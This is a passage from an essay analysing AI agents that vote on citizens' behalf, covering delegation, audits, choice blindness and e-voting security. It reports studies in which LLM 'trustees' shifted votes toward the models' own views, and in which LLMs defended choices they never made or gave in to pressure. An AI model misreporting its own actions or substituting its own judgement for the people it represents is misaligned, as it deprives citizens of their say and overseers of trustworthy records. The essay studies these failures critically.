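| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
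| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees moved most people towards the model's own opinions, especially those who had disagreed with it. For the Republican profiles, at least 43% of votes must have changed. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

On the five proposals with an expert consensus, three of the four models moved closer to the experts when they acted as trustees. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, but every model's own position agreed with the experts on all five, so the shift could reflect the same bias as on the contested proposals. A better test would include questions on which a model's own position contradicts the experts'. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly or ask the voters whether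 they would let a trustee overrule them.

A citizen could knowingly authorise a trustee, as clients do with lawyers, but they would need to know more about it than about a delegate, including how it weighs the future and which way it leans. The two roles are also hard to separate. An agent that predicts how its citizen would vote after ten minutes with the booklet is clearly a delegate, but one that predicts how they would vote after a month of study is close to a trustee, since few citizens would study a measure for that long.

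### What citizens do together

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali assess uses of large language models (LLMs) against six democratic values. Their objections to LLM representatives would apply even if the models predicted citizens' votes correctly. Such a representative treats a citizen's preferences as static, whereas people who argue with one another before a vote sometimes change their minds. It also can't practise civic virtue for anyone. A homeowner who votes for a property tax because the local school needs the money puts other people's interests first, which a machine doesn't do by predicting that vote. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal democratic decisions but see good uses for them in informal public debate.

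A defender could answer that a perfect agent would also predict changes of mind, but it could do so only if the arguments that change people's minds still took place. One citizen can leave the campaign to an agent without much harm, because everyone else goes on arguing. If nearly everyone did so, campaigners would have no reason to knock on doors, and there would be little debate for the agents to take into account.

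Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish between AI as a source of evidence and AI as part of the decision procedure. An AI might predict that many residents would object to a new parking scheme because of its effect on carers. The city government could then ask some carers and change the scheme. The prediction would be evidence that officials could check, and the scheme would change only if they acted on it. If the predicted objections automatically cancelled the scheme, the prediction would be part of the decision procedure.

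Lim and Savulescu also distinguish predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predictions of preferences from inferences about values. They argue that AI can help policymakers look for likely objections, test their beliefs about what the public would accept, and justify proposals. They think these uses can avoid or reduce the usual worries. A voting agent is different because it turns predictions about individuals directly into votes. Published forecasts, which *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* defends, leave voters free to vote as they like. Gersbach and Martinelli's first round would also do so if the twins' choices never counted by default.

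Citizens who stop deciding may also become worse at it. Slater quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that political participation requires a citizen "to weigh interests not his own", and notes that people with no direct role in decisions may lose the motivation to stay informed. Schneier and Sanders similarly fear that people will lose the habit of forming convictions. A confirmation threshold could make the problem worse, because the agent would handle the measures on which the citizen's views are clear and refer only the difficult ones to the citizen, who would have had little practice. Citizens would also need political judgement to notice if the agent no longer represented them.

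This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed here measured it, and measuring it would take years. The effect could also be the opposite for people who never vote, because an agent that asked them for a decision a few times a year might give them practice they don't get now.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman argues that popular initiatives can serve as "safety valves" for public grievances, but only in a country with informed debate and a strong civil society. Generative AI makes it cheap to draft an initiative, gather signatures and send each voter a different argument. Votes could therefore become more frequent while the shared debate that gives them legitimacy disappears. Altman calls this outcome "automated plebiscites" and contrasts it with "augmented deliberation", in which AI supports public debate. He proposes, among other measures,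 a compulsory period for debate after an initiative qualifies and before the vote. He cites Qatar's referendum of November 2024, held only weeks after its announcement, in which 90.6% of voters approved an end to legislative elections.

In Altman's main scenario, people still cast their own votes, but voting agents would make even more frequent votes practical. Schneier and Sanders argue in AI Frontiers that more effective ballot initiatives would also take power away from legislators. A compulsory debate period would achieve little if agents voted from profiles that were not updated to reflect the debate.

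Agents might also make direct democracy calmer. One viral video would change some citizens' minds, but it wouldn't change a profile built up over six years. An agent that ignored the video, however, would be voting on the citizen's settled views rather than predicting how they would vote that day. This may be desirable, but it makes the agent more like a trustee.

### Compared with how people vote now

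Many of these objections compare the agent with a citizen who studies every measure and discusses it with others. Real citizens often follow a party's recommendation, and we don't usually say they have stopped governing themselves. It is fair to compare the agent with these citizens too, and doing so weakens any objection that requires the citizen to have weighed each measure personally.

An agent's prediction is private and different for each citizen, whereas a party gives everyone the same recommendation, which opponents can attack in public. The party's followers know whose judgement they have adopted, and they mark the ballot themselves, which gives them a moment to disagree. The comparison with parties therefore supports a standing instruction to follow a named party more than it supports a vote predicted from a profile.

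The case for voting agents is strongest for people who would otherwise abstain, because an agent can't replace a decision they weren't going to make. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) lists reasons people abstain, but some of these also make good consent harder to obtain. People with weak digital skills may struggle to judge what they are agreeing to, and people who distrust the democratic process have little reason to trust an agent that works within it.

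Agents could deliberate with one another as well as vote, which might restore some of the debate that Lazar and Manuali want to protect. On HABERMOLT, a platform built for this, agents submit opinions on their users' behalf, propose joint statements and rank them. The platform then selects a winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. It had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, when Low and colleagues wrote their report.

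The researchers measured how similar the agents' opinions were within a deliberation, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their existing notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without such an interview began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes didn't produce more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the interviewed users may have had stronger views to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that the opinions partly came from the language models instead of the users.

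The researchers also had two language models judge the winning statements from ten deliberations against statements from nine other methods. HABERMOLT's method represented the agents' opinions best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on them, while a single LLM instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Agents seem to agree most easily on vague principles, which is a problem if the result is meant to become law.

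HABERMOLT is therefore evidence that agents can produce a joint statement, but not that they can replace public debate. Low and colleagues leave open whether the deliberation changes the views of the people the agents represent, since those people are absent for most of it. An agent could report the best opposing argument to its citizen before a vote and ask for a reaction. That would be closer to deliberation between citizens, but would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

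### Which objections depend on silence

Some of these objections apply whenever software takes part in a citizen's decision, while others apply only when an agent votes without the citizen's input.

| Objection | Advice or a suggested vote | Vote unless the citizen objects | Vote without consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citizen didn't authorise the vote | No | Yes, if the citizen never saw the notice or agreed to the system | Yes, without informed and current consent |
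| The citizen made no decision in a hard choice | No | Yes, if the citizen didn't consider the measure | Yes |
| The software's judgement replaces the citizen's | Possible, through biased advice | Possible | Possible, and hardest to notice |
| Citizens lose practice and debate less | Possible | More likely | Most likely |

The first two objections disappear if the citizen has to confirm each vote and thinks about it first. Someone who approves ten suggestions in ten seconds has authorised the votes but has hardly decided anything. For easy choices, this may not matter. A citizen who knowingly lets an agent vote on a limited range of routine measures, and regularly renews that permission, still governs themselves much as someone who appoints a human proxy does.

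Hard choices are different because the citizen hasn't yet decided, even if they have already authorised an agent to vote for them. To respect their self-government, the agent would have to ask them about those measures, even if it could predict their answer.

Individual consent doesn't resolve the last objection either, because a decline in public debate also affects people who never agreed to use an agent. The whole electorate should decide whether to accept that risk, but a referendum on it would carry very little authority if agents cast most of the votes.

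## What should a citizen be able to check after the vote, and does checking work?

Citizens need to know how an agent has been voting to decide sensibly whether to keep using it. A right to audit the agent after a vote would let them learn how and why it voted, and have errors corrected.

Suppose an agent votes no on a housing measure that the citizen it represents supports. The software might have sent the wrong vote. The preference model might have predicted a no from a profile that pointed to a yes. The profile might contain an answer about rent control that the citizen gave by mistake. Or the model might misjudge tenants in general, including this citizen. No single person can detect all of these failures.

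| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Which vote did the agent cast? | The election authority and the citizen together | A way to compare the agent's log with the counted ballot |
| Did the vote follow from the profile? | An independent auditor | The audit record and a working copy of the model |
| Did the profile represent the citizen? | The citizen | The stored answers, in readable form |
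| Did the system treat groups of citizens alike? | An independent auditor | The agents' votes and the real preferences of many citizens |

The agent's log shows only which vote the agent sent. The election authority has to confirm which vote it counted, and ballot secrecy limits what the authority can reveal, even to the voter.

An auditor can check that a vote followed from a profile without knowing the citizen's real views. If the mistaken rent control answer caused the no vote, the auditor would find that the software worked as designed. Only the citizen can point out the mistake. But the citizen can't tell from their own votes whether the agent makes more mistakes for tenants than for landlords. To compare groups, an auditor has to ask many people how they wanted to vote, because the agents' records contain only predictions.

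### What the audit record must hold

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The profile at the time of the vote | Later corrections would change the prediction |
| The origin of each entry in the profile | The citizen's own answers are better evidence than votes the agent cast alone |
| The text of the measure, with any summary the model read | Slanted or hidden wording can change the vote |
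| The exact version of the model | Retraining can change a prediction even if the profile stays the same |
| The provider's instructions and the model's settings | A few words can change the vote, and the settings control how much the output varies |
| The predicted probability and the confirmation threshold | They show whether the agent should have asked the citizen |
| Messages to the citizen, with times and replies | They show whether the citizen had a chance to object |
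| The vote | The auditor compares it with the prediction |

The provider must also keep the old model runnable, because running a newer version on the old profile only shows how the agent would vote today.

An unchanged LLM can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model votes yes in 70% of runs and no in the rest. The chance that an auditor's single rerun matches the original vote is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the record. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly says that tests of LLMs' explanations should not treat a single run as definitive evidence.

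An auditor should repeat the prediction many times with the original settings. If 98 of 100 runs give the recorded vote, the record is credible. If only two do, the record is probably wrong or incomplete. If 55 do, the agent's choice was nearly random, and it should have asked the citizen.

### Explanations that an auditor can test

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had you answered this question differently, the vote would have been no". In the earlier example with three political positions, changing the citizen's only answer from yes to no lowers the probability of a yes on the measure from 0.52 to 0.18, so an agent without a confirmation threshold would have voted no instead of yes. The system can find this, and an auditor can check it, by repeating the calculation with the other answer.

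This kind of explanation is useful because it shows the citizen which answers are worth checking. However, a profile with 30 answers may allow many such explanations. The vote might have been different if the citizen had answered the rent control question differently, changed two answers about taxes, or been twenty years older. A provider could truthfully show only the rent control explanation and still hide that age affected the vote.

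There are two ways to produce a counterfactual with an LLM. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes the usual one, in which an algorithm changes key words in the input and reruns the model until the output changes. The other is to ask the LLM what would have changed its answer. Researchers can test the LLM's suggestion by giving it the altered input in a new conversation, where its original answer can't influence it. The paper calls these self-generated counterfactuals unreliable.

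*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates these explanations on three criteria: whether the change reverses the model's prediction, how small the change is, and how much it overlaps with the evidence human annotators consider relevant. All three matter for a voting agent. "Had you given the opposite answer to all 30 questions" would probably reverse the vote, but the citizen would learn nothing from it. An explanation can also be plausible but wrong, if it cites the reasons a person would give but the change it describes would not reverse the vote.

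Researchers disagree about how conclusive the tests are. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) cites Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, who concluded that LLMs still perform rather poorly at explaining themselves with counterfactuals. But it adds that the three researchers' method is sound only for models that always give the same output for the same input, and proposes a way to extend it. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer, don't suit LLMs' self-explanations at all. It still considers those explanations "questionably faithful", because an LLM generates them in the same way as any other text, without information about how it reached its answer.

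An LLM may even justify a choice it didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen LLMs choose the better of two AI-written responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Some of the models that objected seem to have relied on rereading their own reasoning. When the conversation included DeepSeek-R1's choice but not its reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another test, Wu told the LLMs their real choice but pressured them to change it, and the median model gave in 91% of the time.

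These were not the strongest models available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But if an agent voted no and a citizen asks months later, "Why did you vote yes?", it might fluently defend a yes vote. An audit should therefore take the vote from the stored record and treat the LLM's explanation as a claim to test. If the explanation cites the citizen's answer on rent control, the auditor can change that answer and rerun the model to see whether the vote changes.

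### How many votes to review

If a share e of an agent's votes are wrong and the citizen reviews n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

When 10% of votes are wrong, a citizen who reviews ten votes has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one error. Reaching 95% takes 29 reviews. If they notice only half of the errors in the votes they review, the 10% in the formula becomes 5%, so ten reviews give them a 40% chance and reaching 95% takes 59. At about ten Swiss federal votes a year, 29 votes take about three years to accumulate and 59 take about six.

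A citizen who checks ten votes and finds no errors has only weak evidence that the agent is accurate. An agent that is wrong 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. If the citizen notices only half the errors, an agent that is wrong 52% of the time has the same chance of appearing to make none.

Accuracy figures from surveys suggest that real agents would be wrong more than 10% of the time. If an agent were wrong 25% of the time, a citizen who reviewed ten of its votes would have a 94% chance of encountering at least one error. Judging how bad the agent was would be harder, because the same agent could easily make one error or four in ten votes.

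An auditor can estimate the error rate much more precisely by combining many citizens' reviews. If 1,000 randomly chosen citizens each reviewed one vote, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Comparing two groups takes more people. The auditor would need nearly 700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

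A larger sample doesn't help if people miss errors. Suppose the agents are wrong 10% of the time for both older and younger citizens, but older citizens notice 60% of the errors and younger ones 30%. The reviews would show an error rate of 6% for older citizens and 3% for younger ones, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the system treated older people worse.

### Accepting answers one never gave

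The most relevant evidence on how many errors citizens would notice comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome differs from what one chose. In the first experiment, in 2005, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes showed them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

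Lars Hall, Petter Johansson, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden extended the method to moral and political opinions. (This is not the Andrew Hall who built the AI delegate.) In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements and left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

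The researchers asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants detected about 47% of the reversals, including some they mentioned only when questioned afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Even when participants had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

An experiment during the 2010 Swedish election resembles a citizen's check of a voting agent's profile. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) had people rate 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as a higher petrol tax. For 113 participants, the experimenter covered the answers with a forged set that favoured the other side. Participants explained four of the altered answers on average and corrected 22% of them. When the experimenter added up the answers,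 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false result, compared with less than 2 points in a control group of 47. The researchers' headline figure, that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, overstates the effect because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

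People who accept an altered version of their own answer can still hold the altered opinion a week later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered two answers for each of 140 people, who corrected 48% of the alterations. When people accepted an alteration, their opinion a week later was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 12% for unaltered answers. Opinions shifted more if participants had argued for the false answer than if they had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings.

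This is a serious problem for audits. If the review screen asks a citizen to explain a mistaken answer in their profile, they may adopt it as their own opinion. The profile would then look accurate at the next review.

Other studies found very different detection rates. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the election experiment in person and online before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) looked for traits that predict who notices the manipulation. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), New Yorkers compared the leadership traits of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and the researchers then moved their ratings towards the middle. In Wu's study, people compared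 AI-written responses, as the LLMs did.

| Study | Subject | People who saw altered answers | Alterations noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral statements | 160 | 47% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Swedish election issues | 113 | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | Argentine election issues | 56 | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Argentine election issues | 2,472 | 45% |
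| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Swedish policies | 140 | 48% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | Swedish policies | 118 | 58% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2020 | Clinton and Trump | 69 | 12% |
| Wu | AI-written responses | 50 | 9% |

The detection rate in New York may be low partly because the alterations were smaller and many didn't move an answer to the other side. People noticed between 22% and 58% of the political opinions that researchers reversed, so the 50% in the sampling example is towards the upper end. At 22%, a citizen whose agent is wrong 10% of the time would have a 20% chance of finding an error in ten reviews, and would need 135 reviews to have a 95% chance.

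It is less certain that the alterations change voting intentions than that people fail to notice them. In Argentina, none of the candidate supporters interviewed in person changed their voting intention, and online, the difference in changes between the group whose answers were altered and the control group was not statistically significant. In New York, 94% of participants defended the false moderate result, but they rated the candidates' competence about the same as the control group did.

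When people do correct an answer, they may not realise that someone else caused the error. In the 2019 study, participants attributed about 37% of their corrections to having misunderstood something and 29% to a change of mind. They blamed the equipment for most of the rest. A citizen who reacted like this would correct the profile without reporting a fault, so the operator's error statistics would be too low. Participants corrected answers more reliably only when they held extreme opinions. Being interested in politics or considering the issue important didn't clearly help.

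### Noticing without objecting

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that people in these experiments often notice the swap and keep quiet. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs, and a computer sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time and identified more after the researchers revealed the trick, for a total of 92%. Their pupils also widened after swaps they hadn't reported, which suggests surprise. Nine of the ten participants who never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

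With faces instead of photographs, the combined figure was only 72%, and neither experiment involved political opinions. Another objection is that people accept altered political answers because they had no real opinion. The Lund researchers reply in *How to change the opinion on opinion change* that the altered attitudes persist over time, which random answers would not do. The unaltered answers in their 2018 experiment were also stable, which counts against this objection too.

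For an audit, a citizen who notices an error but doesn't report it is nearly as bad as one who doesn't notice, because the error stays in the profile either way. But failure to report may be easier to fix. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*). Citizens might therefore object more often if the review screen warns of frequent mistakes than if it presents the profile as an official record.

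The experiments don't perfectly match the task of auditing a voting agent. Participants saw a false version of an answer they had given minutes earlier, which is most like checking a profile for wrong entries. A citizen reviewing a vote that the agent cast alone has no earlier choice to remember and has to imagine what they would have chosen. None of these experiments measured how well people do that. On the other hand, the researchers concealed the alterations, whereas an audit asks people to look for errors.

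A better check would ask for the citizen's own choice before revealing the agent's, so that it doesn't rely on recognition. This would work for past votes as well as new predictions. The system could check profile answers the same way, by asking the original question again with the stored answer hidden. A disagreement might still mean that the citizen has changed their mind, but the system would at least detect the disagreement.

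Checking takes more effort than reading a list of past votes. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) explains why the list isn't enough. People can't object to a choice they don't notice, and they may not recognise something as a choice if the software presents it as a fact. They also can't correct errors they miss, and those corrections could have improved the model. For example, "Your agent supported the climate law because you care about the environment" hides at least two choices: how the agent interpreted the law and what it inferred about the citizen.

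### Remedies and their timing

A citizen who finds an error can correct the profile at any time. The correction improves later predictions but does not change past votes. It should also make the agent recalculate its upcoming votes, since a mistaken answer about rent control could affect several measures on the same ballot.

Changing the vote is the most complete remedy, but it has to happen before the count. The election authority must be able to find the citizen's ballot and replace it. Once officials have separated ballots from names to protect secrecy, they can't withdraw one person's vote, even if everyone agrees it was wrong.

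Citizens could be compensated after the count, but it's hard to say what they should receive. A single wrong vote almost never changes the result, so the measurable loss is usually zero, although the citizen has lost their say. If thousands of wrong votes did change the result, people who had voted without an agent would also be harmed, and paying the agents' users would not help them. A citizen who had to prove how the agent voted to claim compensation would also have to reveal a secret ballot. Fining providers with high error rates would avoid this problem, since an auditor could estimate the rates from a sample.

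Only contesting the result can undo the collective damage, and that requires evidence about the vote total. Suppose a measure passes by 510,000 votes to 490,000, and agents cast 400,000 of them. An auditor asks 1,000 randomly chosen users of these agents how they had wanted to vote. The agents wrongly voted yes for 8% of them and wrongly voted no for 5%. The net error is 3% of the agents' votes, or 12,000 votes. Moving those votes from yes to no gives 498,000 to 502,000, so the measure should have failed.

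But the margin of error for the net figure is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true number could be from about 3,000 to 21,000 votes. The result was wrong only if the number exceeds 10,000, or 2.5%. To distinguish 3% from that threshold, the auditor would need answers from about 20,000 users. By then, these users would also know the result, so some might misremember their earlier view, and those on the losing side would have a reason to claim that their agent had misrepresented them.

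Even conclusive evidence of distortion would justify holding the vote again rather than declaring the other side the winner, because the corrected total is an estimate. A second vote takes time, and opinions may change in the meantime. If the measure has already taken effect, some of its consequences, such as the demolition of a historic building, may be permanent even if a court annuls it.

Citizens have more remedies if they are notified before the vote rather than after it. The Canton of Geneva's proposed twin would notify its citizen in advance. Suppose that agents are about to cast 100,000 wrong votes, 60% of the affected citizens read the notice, and half of those recognise the mistake. They can correct 30,000 votes before the count. If they read the notice a week after the count, they could correct none.

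The other 70,000 wrong votes would still be cast, so notifying citizens is no substitute for asking them to confirm. Notification also shares some weaknesses with later review. Citizens may accept a prediction they would never have chosen, or see a problem and do nothing.

An auditor could also test the agents before the count by asking a random sample of citizens how they intend to vote, comparing their answers with the agents' hidden predictions, and calculating the false-yes and false-no rates for that measure. If the gap between the rates exceeded a limit set in advance, the agents would have to ask their citizens instead of voting. With 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents in the sample, the margin of error for the gap would be about four percentage points. The auditor could then detect the gap between a false-no rate of 30% and a false-yes rate of 20%, but not the two-point gap that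 can produce a tie when 52% of citizens support a measure.

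## Can machine-cast votes be audited without revealing how people voted?

An audit record that lets a citizen check their agent's vote also lets them prove that vote to someone else. An employer could ask staff to show the record before paying a bonus, a relative could demand to see it, and a vote buyer could make payment depend on it. Election designers therefore aim for receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted. According to a University of Tartu course page, strong verification gives good evidence that a result is right, but it also lets voters prove how they voted, which makes coercion and vote-buying possible. In an account of Estonia's internet voting, Priit Vinkel writes that one of the system's main requirements is that voters cannot prove how they voted.

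Anyone who holds the profile, the model and the text of the measure can run the model again and get the vote, so deleting the vote from the record doesn't keep it secret. If a stranger ran the model on the profile of a citizen who votes in person, the result would only be a guess, and might be wrong a quarter of the time. When an agent votes, the same calculation gives the vote it cast, even if the agent misjudged the citizen. A single leak could therefore expose years of past votes and many future ones, leaving uncertain only those on which the agent consulted the citizen.

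A buyer could also pay citizens to answer the questionnaire a certain way, watch them do it, and let their agents cast the votes for years. With paper ballots, the buyer has to pay again for each referendum.

### Three checks and a missing one

End-to-end verifiability means people can check a vote's path from the voter's device to the final result. *Short Voting Codes For Practical Code Voting* (2023), which proposes a voting protocol for Switzerland, covers the three usual steps. A voting agent adds an earlier step, shown in the top row.

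| Step | What should hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| From preference to intended vote | The agent chooses the vote its citizen would choose | The agent predicts no for a supporter |
| Cast as intended | The device sends the chosen vote | Malicious software changes yes to no |
| Recorded as cast | The ballot box receives the vote unchanged | Someone intercepts the vote on the way |
| Counted as recorded | The total includes every valid recorded vote and no others | Someone adds ballots before the count |

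In an ordinary election, voters decide for themselves how to vote, so officials have nothing to check before the vote is cast. An AI agent has to predict how the citizen would vote. If the prediction is wrong, the vote can pass all three of the usual checks and still not be the one the citizen wanted.

Risk-limiting audits have the same blind spot. Auditors first choose a risk limit, such as 5%, which means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming the result. They then draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand.

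One common version keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the winner's reported share is s, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 2s, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s). With a 5% limit, the auditors stop when the score reaches 20. This takes about 3,800 ballots on average if the winner has 52% of the votes, and about 950 if the winner has 54%.

In an earlier example, 52% of citizens supported a measure, but it lost with 54% of votes against it because the agents misjudged 30% of supporters and 20% of opponents. If the agents had printed every vote on paper, an audit of about 950 ballots would typically confirm the measure's defeat, and so would a perfect recount. Paper is good evidence in an ordinary election because voters mark or check it themselves, but printing an agent's prediction adds no evidence of what the citizen wanted.

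### Return codes in Switzerland

The Swiss ordinance on electronic voting, issued by the Federal Chancellery (2022), requires a system to keep votes secret and expose any manipulation that falsifies the result. Each voter must receive proof that the system registered their vote as entered. Auditors must receive proof that the result includes all the registered votes and no others, and must check that proof with equipment isolated from the rest of the system.

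SwissCommunity's *electronic voting greater security thanks to verifiability* explains how voters check their own votes. Each voter has a printed list with one code for yes, one for no and one for a blank answer. After the voter chooses, the system sends back a code, which the voter compares with the list before finally casting the vote. The codes are random and differ between voters, so software that secretly changed a yes to a no couldn't determine which code to display.

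This check requires a person to compare the codes with a paper list. If a citizen scanned the list so that an agent could vote alone, compromised software could display any code on it. But a citizen who compares the codes personally has to be present for every vote, which amounts to confirming each one.

The list can also become a receipt, because anyone who sees it with the returned code learns the vote. The *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025), from the OSCE's election-monitoring office (ODIHR), cites the office's own guidance that systems with such codes need extra measures to protect secrecy.

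Under another Swiss rule, people who haven't voted electronically can request proof, after voting closes, that the system registered no vote with their credentials. With a similar rule for voting agents, a citizen who had switched off their agent could check that it hadn't voted anyway.

The guarantees also depend on how the operator organises its staff. The protocol in *Short Voting Codes For Practical Code Voting* divides the work among several control components, only one of which has to be trustworthy. Swiss Post, which runs the system now in use, has four, but the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* found that all six members of one team had access to all of them. Separate machines can therefore end up under the control of the same people. Swiss Post has since introduced supervision for physical access.

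Swiss internet voting is still a trial. For the votes of 29 November 2026, the authorities expected about 222,000 people to be eligible, just under 4% of the electorate, according to PCtipp's *Estland führt Stimmabgabe per Smartphone ein* (2026). Five cantons took part. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that Neuchâtel offered internet voting for the first time since 2019, and that 9,755 of its 19,115 registered users voted online. Graubünden plans to extend internet voting to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February 2027.

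The Federal Chancellery says the 2019 interruption followed the discovery of flaws in both Swiss Post's old system and the one it was developing. The company's latest public security test found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

### The locked ballot box in Basel

On 8 March, officials in the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 votes they had received from citizens who live abroad or have disabilities. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports that all the USB sticks holding the code for the electronic ballot box had failed. The canton has suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026.

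The Federal Chancellery found no sign of a fault in the voting system itself, and the results were too clear for the missing votes to have changed them, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026). Swissinfo reported that prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after finding grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. The cantonal government accepted that it had violated one voter's political rights. The Federal Supreme Court then refused to hear her further appeal because she already had the finding she had asked for.

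Three other cantons received permission to continue in June. They had agreed on additional types of storage media and revised checklists, among other precautions, according to PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026).

Verification can show voters that their votes reached the ballot box, but it can't decrypt those votes. If officials lose the key to the encryption that keeps votes secret, they can't count them. Even an association of cryptology researchers had to cancel an internal election for this reason, according to SRF. An encrypted audit record of an agent's votes would carry the same risk.

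### Repeat voting in Estonia

Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005, and 51.2% of voters used it in the 2023 parliamentary election. Online voters vote on a computer and can check their vote with a separate phone app, but only within 15 minutes and at most three times, according to European Pravda's *На парламентских выборах в Эстонии можно будет проголосовать и со смартфона* (2026).

A vote buyer could watch a voter cast a vote and check it. Estonia guards against this by letting people vote again. The State Electoral Office's *Introduction to i-voting* explains that only the last electronic vote counts, and that a paper vote overrides any electronic one, even if it is cast on election day. A buyer who watches someone vote electronically therefore can't know whether they will later replace that vote.

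This only helps people who get another chance to vote in private. Estonian politicians have complained of pressure on residents of care homes, who may depend on the person pressuring them. ODIHR recommends a legal duty to look for suspicious patterns, such as several people voting one after another on the same device, and to audit these cases after the election. It also accepts that internet voting, like other methods, can't fully satisfy every electoral principle at once.

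Before counting, officials remove voters' digital signatures from the votes. Auditors later mix the anonymised votes and confirm that the result stays the same. Observers can run similar checks. ERR News' *Research at TalTech raises questions about e-voting* describes a dispute over whether someone could add ballots during the earlier sorting stage without auditors noticing. The State Electoral Office replied that auditors had checked this stage by hand, and that the audit software for the 2024 European election included a fix that one of the researchers had proposed.

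In October 2026, Estonia's electoral committee decided to allow voting by smartphone in the next parliamentary election. ERR News' *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027 election* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court overturned this decision. The court found that the state couldn't adequately supervise distribution of the voting app by Google and Apple, which would have applied their own terms and might have had to modify the app's files. Voting by computer remains available for the election of 1–7 March 2027. The court accepted app stores as a way to distribute the vote-checking app, whose role it considered secondary. An AI agent that chose the vote as well as sending it would have an even more important role than the voting app.

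### Protecting citizens who use an agent

Repeat voting would need a different rule for agents. If the last vote always counted, an agent that voted on Saturday could cancel the vote its citizen cast on Friday. The citizen's own vote should therefore take priority regardless of which was cast first, as an Estonian paper vote overrides an electronic one.

Letting citizens secretly override their agents would also make recomputed votes less reliable, since the profile reveals only what the agent chose. But the agent couldn't learn from an override, because saving it in the profile would reveal it. And if only 2% of citizens overrode their agents, someone who recomputed the votes would still get 98% of them right.

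Local processing keeps the profile and the model on the citizen's own device, so no company or authority holds the political profiles of an entire electorate. This limits the model's size and makes the model harder for auditors to inspect. Citizens would still have to trust whoever distributes the software and its updates, which was the Estonian court's concern. Local storage also gives little protection against a partner who knows the phone's passcode.

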